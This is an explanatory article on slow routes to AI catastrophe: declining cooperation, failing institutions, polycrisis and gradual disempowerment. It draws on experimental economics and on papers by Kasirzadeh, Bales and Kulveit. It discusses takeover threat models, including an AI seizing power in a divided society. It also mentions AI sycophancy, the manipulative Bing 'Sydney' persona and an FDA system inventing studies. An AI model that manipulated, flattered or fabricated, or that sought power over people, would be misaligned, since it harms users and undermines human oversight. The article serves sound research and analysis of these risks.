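# Declining cooperation and failing institutions as routes to AI catastrophe

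## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could gradually lead to a catastrophe by eroding people's cooperation, honesty and trust in one another. Courts, a free press, scientific peer review and other institutions that depend on these habits may then weaken, until a society can no longer notice and correct its mistakes. The best-known scenarios for an AI catastrophe are more sudden, such as an AI system escaping human control or someone using one to design a deadly virus.

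The argument is a chain of four links:

1. AI changes how people inform themselves, deal with each other and decide things together.
2. Prosocial behaviour (roughly, acting for others at some cost to oneself) and trust decline as a result.
3. Institutions that depend on them fail.
4. A catastrophe follows that working institutions would have prevented or repaired.

A person can accept any one of these links and doubt the next. Keeping them apart matters because a series of plausible steps may be improbable as a whole. Suppose someone gives each link a 70 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. (The numbers are only an illustration. Institutions may also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI may damage them without first making anyone less cooperative.)

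The change in habits at the start of the chain is well under way. In November 2026 Adam Fry of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said the chatbot had gone from one billion users to 1.2 billion in two months. Fry also put its volume of search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). OpenAI has not explained how it made that comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). In the United States, about half of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The full survey report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), found that about a quarter use them daily and one in ten use them for emotional support.

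Those figures measure reach, and wide use could help or harm. The literature review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) cites work in which AI helps large groups build consensus, and other work that links it to misinformation and weaker social trust.

The later links are more contested. One proposed mechanism for a decline in prosocial behaviour is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with users or approve of what they did, whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic AI weakened people's intentions to act prosocially, though a change in stated intentions may not lead to a lasting change in conduct. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI causes institutions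 to fail. Andrew Perlman posted a reply in January 2026. The step from failed institutions to catastrophe has the least direct evidence, since nobody has yet observed such a catastrophe.

### The main terms

*Prosocial behaviour* means acting to benefit others or a group at some personal sacrifice. Examples include cooperating on a shared task, volunteering, apologising, and telling the truth when lying would be to one's advantage.

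*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) gives a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from other people. *Social trust* is trust in strangers, such as the belief that whoever finds a lost wallet will return it. *Institutional trust* is the expectation that a court, a newspaper or a health agency will do its job. People can have plenty of one and little of the other, so social trust can fall without institutional trust falling too.

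An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations that organises what people do together. It is broader than any one organisation, so the free press can survive when a newspaper goes bankrupt. Hartzog and Silbey, who are concerned with the rule of law, universities and the press, describe such institutions as the way complex societies encourage cooperation and stability while adapting to changing circumstances. Adaptation matters more for the argument about catastrophe, because a society that can still adapt has a chance of repairing whatever else AI damages.

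*Institutional failure* can mean two different things. An institution may stop functioning, as when a court has such a large backlog that it no longer decides cases. Or it may keep functioning without serving its purpose, as Australia's welfare administration did under Robodebt, a scheme in which officials relied on automated income calculations to demand repayments that many recipients did not owe. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) quotes a Royal Commission inquiry that later called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The software was simple by present standards, so the case is evidence about automation in general more than about current AI.

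*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* also describes how people who expect arbitrary treatment can then withdraw from public institutions, which further undermines the institutions' legitimacy. Here the failure comes before the distrust, whereas the four-link chain has them in the opposite order, and each may well make the other worse.

*Resilience* is the ability of a society or institution to keep working through a shock, or to recover afterwards. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Even enormous damage does not meet this definition if humanity can recover from it. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and wrecked institutions across Europe and Asia, but many of the countries involved rebuilt theirs within a generation. Institutional decline would end in an existential catastrophe only if it also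 destroyed the means of recovery, or left humanity exposed to something else that did.

### Why cooperation needs support

Economists study cooperation with a *public goods game*. Four players hold 10 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 40 tokens to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody gives, each player ends with 10. But if one player free rides by keeping all 10 tokens while the others give all of theirs, the pot grows from 30 tokens to 48. Each player receives 12 from it, so the free rider ends with 22 and the others with 12.

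A player who gives *g* tokens earns 10 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*, where *G* is the total that all four players give. Each token given yields 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the giver, who ends up 0.6 tokens worse off. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. Four such players end with 10 tokens each, when they could have had 16 each by giving everything.

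Real players begin more generously than that but give less over time. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, cites a survey of 12 such experiments. In the early rounds, players contributed on average between 40 and 60 per cent of what they held, but in the final round 73 per cent of players gave nothing.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to a common preference for contributing if others do, but somewhat less than they do. These small shortfalls compound. If every player gave 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that began at 10 tokens each would fall to about 3.5 ten rounds later, even if no player had set out to exploit the rest.

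Fehr and Gächter tested whether players could stop the decline by punishing free riders. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round, with the same 1.6 multiplier. Every student played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten with an extra stage, in which players saw what each member of the group had given and could pay to punish any of them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30.

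Some students stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"). Others changed groups at random every round ("strangers"), so a punisher was unlikely to benefit later from the target's better behaviour. Purely selfish players would never punish under these rules, so the threat of punishment would be empty.

The students punished anyway, and contributions rose steeply.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
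|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the partners gave all 20 tokens, whereas 53 per cent of the same students gave nothing in the final round without it. Players mainly punished members who gave less than the rest of the group. On 125 occasions, partners punished someone who had held tokens back, and in 89 per cent of these cases the punished player gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Because punishment costs both sides money, groups at first earned less than they did without it. By the last round, partners earned about 20 per cent more and strangers about 10 per cent more.

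Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. The same students played in both halves of the session, so the difference came from the rules.

### Norms, institutions and the limits of punishment

Later experiments complicate this picture. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the main set of experiments punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent, but it left groups poorer. On a scale where 0 stands for the earnings of a group that gives nothing and 1 for those of a group that gives everything, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. (A second set found a smaller fall, from 0.72 to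 0.68, at the edge of statistical significance.)

The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. It raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80 in some settings and cut them from 0.78 to 0.44 in others. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate.

Results also vary between societies. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a version of the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, students in the most cooperative city gave 90 per cent of their tokens and those in the least cooperative gave 29 per cent. In some places players punished generous members as harshly as free riders, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment, and this cancelled the gain in cooperation. Such "antisocial punishment" was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

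Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies from 18 societies, with 7,361 participants, and found that punishment promoted cooperation more strongly where trust was high. One might expect the opposite, because people in low-trust societies would contribute only under pressure. Balliet and Van Lange suggest that people in high-trust societies count on one another to enforce the rules, and that free riders there may feel guilty when punished, whereas free riders elsewhere might get angry. These are correlations across a small number of countries, so they cannot establish that trust makes punishment work. If it does, a society that loses trust will have more free riding and a weaker remedy for it.

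The Zurich students enforced a *norm*, a shared expectation about how to behave that people back with approval and disapproval. Private enforcement has limits outside a laboratory. In the working-paper version of their study, Fehr and Gächter (1999) recall the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed into petrol queues and someone shot one queue-jumper dead.

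Institutions take over much of this work. Police and courts punish by known rules, with less risk to the person who complains. Tax offices, auditors and reporters find out who has not contributed, information the Zurich students could read off a screen. Citizens who expect the tax office to catch evaders have less reason to fear that they are the only ones paying.

These experiments have limited relevance to the claim because none involved AI, and a four-person game for small sums differs greatly from a country's politics. They do show that cooperation can fade within ten rounds among people who began by cooperating, if they have no way to enforce it among themselves. They also suggest that such enforcement works poorly where trust and the rule of law are already weak.

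### Slow and sudden routes

On the *slow route*, many smaller harms build up and interact until a society can no longer recover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "accumulative" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

On the *sudden route*, one abrupt and very large event, such as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, kills humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "decisive".

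Most of the debate is among four views. One, expressed in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms add up to collapse. Another is "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, people lose influence over them, and institutions keep running but stop serving people. Other researchers regard sudden catastrophe as the main danger, in line with the philosopher Toby Ord's picture of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Others expect societies to notice the damage and adapt.

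Much of this disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects adaptation may accept that chatbots make people less cooperative but deny that this will cause courts and newspapers to fail. Someone who fears an AI takeover may agree that institutions are weakening but think the takeover would come long before their decline was complete.

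## The view that many smaller harms add up to collapse

Research on existential risk long concentrated on single events that could kill everyone, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that slower and more tangled declines could be just as deadly. They adapted a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

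A hazard is an external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, as when a city stands on a fault line. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation. Its main implication is that a small hazard can ruin a society that is fragile enough. Liu and colleagues accept that something must still set off the collapse, but it could be a minor event, like the grain of sand that brings down a sandcastle. (They also accept that a few hazards would be so large that a society's strength would hardly matter.)

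One of their examples concerns AI. Unemployment from automation, frequent cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make the public distrust regulators and make governments less able to cooperate with each other. The world would then be worse at dealing with climate change, engineered diseases and AI itself.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) traced more of these connections, starting from AI systems that already existed. A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely without itself causing one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive such a war, but it could push the countries involved to build or use worse weapons.

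In one causal chain that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media increase political polarisation, politicians become less willing to compromise, and laws against serious dangers fail to pass. In another, false information erodes trust in government, so fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines in the next pandemic. They describe the paper as a first step, and they do not quantify these links or say much about AI's benefits.

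### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In those chains, a familiar danger such as a pandemic finally causes the deaths. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that the accumulated harms could themselves bring civilisation down, by wearing away society's resilience until a triggering event sets off the collapse. She sketches this path as a zigzag, because societies partly recover along the way but become more fragile overall.

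She describes the process with ideas from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It has four stages, which a large blackout can illustrate:

1. *Perturbation*: something small goes wrong, such as the failure of one power station.
2. *Propagation*: the disturbance spreads through existing connections, as neighbouring stations take on the missing load.
3. *Cascade*: the effects grow as they spread. Overloaded stations fail, and each failure adds to the load on the rest.
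4. *Catastrophic transition*: the system passes a tipping point and changes abruptly. The whole grid goes dark.

With AI, the perturbation might be a flaw in one model whose output other systems use. Those systems build on the error, and their output may feed it back to the first model. Kasirzadeh expects similar loops in society. For example, a government might expand surveillance and respond to the resulting protests with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

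### A "perfect storm" in 2040

To show how such harms could combine, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants help run homes and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. Fake messages imitate friends and colleagues so well that people can no longer trust private correspondence either. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make pathogens deadlier.

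Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens closely. People censor themselves even when nobody is watching, so surveillance leads directly to the loss of free expression. AI systems also single out some groups for unfair scrutiny, which deepens existing inequalities.

In this scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, which use AI to wage economic warfare on each other. Automated trading systems react to one another and amplify market swings.

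Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash during the blackouts, and the economic losses set off riots. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order falter. In the turmoil, small faults in AI systems grow into failures in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

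The five kinds of harm interact mostly after the attack. Before it, only surveillance and the loss of rights are closely linked. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier decline contributed to the collapse, because an attack that blacked out three continents might devastate a healthy society too. Kasirzadeh also ends the story in "a state of global dysfunction" in which irreversible collapse is possible, without describing what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

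### Two routes and two kinds of regulation

The alternative that Kasirzadeh has in mind is the standard story about a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, which pursues some goal at humanity's expense. She contrasts the two routes on three points:

| | Sudden route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
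| Spread | Through almost every part of society | Along particular connections between sectors |
| Development | Rapid and in one direction, with nothing to check it | Gradual, as disruptions interact and society's ability to correct itself declines |

For the sudden route, she recommends central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and joint emergency plans. Because the slow route has no single laboratory for inspectors to visit, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would use both approaches together.

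These bodies would need to know when the combined damage was approaching a dangerous level, and nobody yet does. Kasirzadeh leaves finding such thresholds to later research and calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis, but she sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden catastrophe.

She also answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would last, since the same connections can carry vaccines and aid.

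The other objection is that such a complex process may be impossible to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor the process closely. She may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to test for now, because almost any social harm could count as contributing to a future collapse.

Other philosophers have taken up her distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that an existing model of AI risk leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including hers.

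### Bales's polycrisis model

A *polycrisis* consists of several harms that interact so that together they are worse than the sum of each alone. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether AI could cause one severe enough to end in existential catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many people and human institutions continue to hold power, and no single actor can defy the rest of the world.
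- AI speeds up social and technological change, but people can still follow it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none has a limitless goal like that of the hypothetical AI that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

These assumptions exclude the standard takeover story at the outset, but some of his paths lead to worlds where they no longer hold. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and plays a central part in the economy.

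The argument consists of three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new or more widely available weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His argument does not require all of them to occur. To show the scale, he cites WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bales finished the paper in February 2025 and asks readers to treat this part as a snapshot of that time.

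INTERACTION is the claim that these harms do much more damage together than they would separately. If a wave of cyberattacks and a disinformation campaign would each do 10 units of damage alone, for instance, the two together would do well over 20. The main reason is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. Bales describes four ways in which this could happen:

- *Inequality causes unrest.* Drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he describes how growing inequality makes more people seek a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from an alienated public. The conflict leaves the state less able to act.
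- *Crises exhaust institutions.* At the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, British health services had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can also wear down people's willingness to respond.
- *Elites do not act.* People with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the damage and have less reason to repair it, although they hold much of the power to do so.
- *People cannot agree on the facts.* Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to reach a consensus on what is wrong and what to do.

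These mechanisms are plausible, but they rest on uncertain premises. The first and third depend on AI increasing inequality substantially. Bales acknowledges that AI could instead raise demand for human work, although he thinks wages might still fall for a time. He also notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. Harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage.

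Bales is particularly concerned about feedback loops. Disinformation could make a society function worse and so raise unemployment, which alienates people and leaves them more receptive to disinformation. The total harm depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. If each round adds half as much, the total is twice the original harm (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the original, and if the rounds do not shrink, the harm grows without limit. Bales gives no such figures, and nobody knows which of these cases AI resembles.

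### From polycrisis to existential catastrophe

The last claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the interacting harms could be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to amount to one. Bales gives three main ways this could happen.

In one scenario, a few people, companies or countries gain extreme power. They receive most of AI's benefits, while autonomous weapons and surveillance help autocrats control everyone else. Disinformation and poor coordination prevent existing institutions from intervening in time. If the new rulers can keep their power indefinitely, most people may suffer, or at least miss out on a much better future.

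Another path is a gradual loss of control. Companies and governments that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most important choices. These systems may serve the interests of particular groups. They may also maximise something easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. A group that stopped using them would fall behind its rivals, so nobody can easily withdraw. This path closely resembles gradual disempowerment.

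The third is an AI takeover, which becomes easier in a society already in polycrisis. AI systems may already hold considerable power, and a divided public is less likely to recognise the danger or organise against it. An AI would therefore need less ability to succeed, and a weaker desire for power would be enough to make the attempt seem worthwhile.

Bales adds in a footnote that a weakened society might succumb to a pandemic or nuclear war that it could otherwise have prevented or survived, or that someone might use a new weapon that AI had helped develop.

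Several of these outcomes are not collapses in the ordinary sense. Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, the state may be stronger than ever. Bales suggests that a weak state could fall to a coup, and that the new rulers could then use AI to tighten their hold.

He does not argue that any of this is likely, only that polycrisis deserves investigation. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. For the same reason, he sets aside AI's benefits, including the possibility that it will help cyber defenders more than attackers. An estimate of the probability of polycrisis would have to include these benefits.

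### Which steps have arguments behind them

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful standard for judging such accounts, which is that they must separately explain the initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery.

The early steps of the slow route are fairly well supported. Kasirzadeh and Bales both cite research on particular harms from AI, and Bales gives concrete reasons why one harm could worsen another. But his best evidence for these interactions comes from history and from COVID-19, so he has to assume that AI would produce similar effects.

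Neither shows that society's resilience will fall overall. Showing that would require comparing the damage with the repairs and benefits that accompany it. The global collapse appears only in Kasirzadeh's imagined scenario for 2040.

The argument that many smaller harms could add up to a permanent outcome is stronger for domination than for collapse. A dictator with AI surveillance would work hard to stay in power, which is a reason to expect the regime to last. Nothing comparable would keep an economy in ruins, and the rebuilding after the Second World War suggests that people would try to restore it.

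### Damage against repair

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each year it loses 4 points through harms from AI and regains 2 through repair, so after *t* years it has 100 − 2*t*. A shock of size 60 causes collapse if resilience is 60 or less. The society could withstand that shock in year 5, when it has 90 points, but not from year 20 onward. If repair rose to 4 points a year from the start, resilience would stay at 100 and a shock of that size would never cause collapse.

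In reality the rate of repair would probably change as the damage mounted. *Reinforcing feedback* makes a change grow. Suppose a society loses 4 points of resilience each year and regains 4 per cent of its current level, because working institutions do the repairing. At 100 points it regains the 4 it loses. But if a single setback takes it down to 90, it regains only 3.6, and its resilience falls a little faster every year.

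*Correcting feedback* works against a change. A society might regain 2 points of resilience a year plus a tenth of whatever it has lost so far, because visible damage prompts people to act. Its resilience then falls more and more slowly and levels off at 80.

| Repair each year (damage is always 4 points) | Resilience after 20 years | When a shock of 60 would cause collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 60 | From year 20 |
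| 3 points | 80 | From year 40 |
| 4 points | 100 | Never |
| 4 per cent of current resilience, after a setback of 10 points | 78 | From year 36 |
| 2 points plus a tenth of the total loss | 82 | Never |

After 20 years, the societies in the last two rows look almost alike, although one is heading for collapse and the other has nearly stopped declining. The monitoring bodies that Kasirzadeh proposes would therefore have to measure both the current state of institutions and whether repair speeds up or slows down as damage accumulates.

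Corrective feedback works only if people notice the damage. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why they may not. First, slow harms lack a dramatic event that attracts attention. Second, their causes are hard to separate. A lonely person may use a chatbot because of loneliness, become lonelier because of the chatbot, or both. Third, slow harms are harder to measure than a single dangerous answer, which a tester can copy and inspect.

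Li and colleagues' main example concerns trust between people. A user repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, and would pass a safety test. But over many conversations, the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, since long use can also help people and some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. To distinguish harmful from helpful use, they want researchers to follow users over time as well as test individual answers.

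## The view that institutions keep running but stop serving people

Slow harms would be even harder to notice if nothing visibly broke down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which companies, governments and the media keep running, perhaps better than before, while people lose their influence over them. This could happen if people and organisations keep choosing AI over human workers, advisers and companions because it is cheaper or better, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys its instructions.

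The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
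5. A loss of influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

The argument relies mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people protects people more than deliberate steering does, and that its importance is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

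### The economy

People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas produce it for wages, which they spend on things other people make. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most consumers have money because they can do useful work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. Companies that insist on human decisions would then lose business to rivals that do not. AI is also easy to copy, and employers owe it no minimum wage or social insurance. Even the expectation of automation could speed up automation, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

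Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of income fell from 60 to 12 per cent, they would be twice as rich but control much less of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

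One objection is that people own the businesses, so the profits are still human income, even if only a few people receive it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee, which would leave them little real control over what their property was doing.

The share of income that goes to workers is one sign of how far an economy depends on them. Official figures show a long decline in this share in the United States, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive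 less than half.

Most of the decline happened before AI could have had much to do with it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which gives higher figures and on which the share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports. The share was already down to 55.3 per cent by 2025 (Scheid, 2026), so roughly three-quarters of the fall had happened by then. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that the share had reached its lowest level since the Great Depression by 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline.

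Workers' share of income has fallen much faster since 2025, and AI may have contributed. But the income that workers do not receive goes to business owners as profit, interest or rent, so the figures show a shift from workers to owners more than from people to machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Good wages would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the first part of the transition and then collapse before automation is complete.

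### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Some, such as a recipe or a way of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. This has limited the harm they could do, because a community with ruinous customs tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the customs disappeared with it.

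AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas, so an idea could spread widely without benefiting the people exposed to it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The case did little harm, and much of the spread was due to people rather than AI systems.

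A separate danger is that AI could devise and test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took decades to learn to cope with spam, online radicalisation and addictive games.

In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. At the other extreme, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, and people can neither understand nor benefit from it.

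The cultural argument is harder to assess than the economic one. Culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to tell when a culture has stopped serving them. A generation that grew up with AI companions might be content with them.

### The state

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax are less involved in politics.

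Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from workers. If neglecting schools would eventually cut workers' tax payments by a tenth, or 8 units, then spending 5 units on schools is worthwhile. If AI companies later pay 90 of the 100 units and workers only 10, the same neglect would cost the government just 1 unit, so a government interested only in revenue would let the schools decay.

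AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, and surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might be unable to follow it without an AI of their own. Rivalry between countries would make these changes hard to resist, since a government that kept people in these roles might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

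Real governments care about more than revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work or fight again (though they do vote). So established rights can survive even when a government depends somewhat less on its people. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. No government has yet managed entirely without its people, so there is no precedent for how one would treat them.

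### Why the losses might spread and last

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the three systems will keep each other in check through governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments.

- *Influence can also do harm.* The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.
- *A remedy can move the problem elsewhere.* If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protects people from harmful AI content gains power over what they see and hear.
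- *The same pressures act everywhere at once.* Companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to use more AI, so there may be no healthy system left to repair the others.

The loss could be permanent because people would have given up the means of reversing it. Past regimes, even brutal ones, all relied on people, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. A regime with automated factories, police and armies would not have that weakness. Its citizens would have little money or leverage, and fewer of the skills needed to take the work back. At worst, people could lose access to the resources they need to survive, and humanity would die out.

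The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 would be obvious to everyone. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, output could grow, crime could fall and public services could improve. Elections might continue even though important decisions no longer depended on voters or even politicians.

Gradual disempowerment therefore better explains why the damage would last, but it requires more to happen first. AI would have to replace people almost everywhere, including in the army, and people would have to allow this while they still had votes, property and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public. They think nobody has a plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

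### Hartzog and Silbey on ordinary use

Hartzog and Silbey also expect harm from AI that works as intended, but they focus on systems already in use and do not assume that AI will surpass people at most work. Their paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions* (UC Law Journal, 2026), calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

In this view, an institution consists mainly of the norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine or journalism. It lasts because people inside and outside it believe in its purpose, and because experienced members teach newcomers how to do things properly. Its ranks and roles make someone responsible for each decision. It can also change course. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and infant deaths after vaccination had largely defeated the disease.

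Hartzog and Silbey borrow the idea of an *affordance*, a feature of an object that encourages a certain use, as the shape of a coffee mug encourages people to lift it. They argue that AI has three affordances that damage institutions.

The first concern is that AI erodes expertise by encouraging people to hand over skilled work. Even when the system does the work correctly, staff lose practice and newcomers no longer learn from colleagues. If it makes a mistake, someone must find and correct it, or the error spreads. Hartzog and Silbey cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, invented studies.

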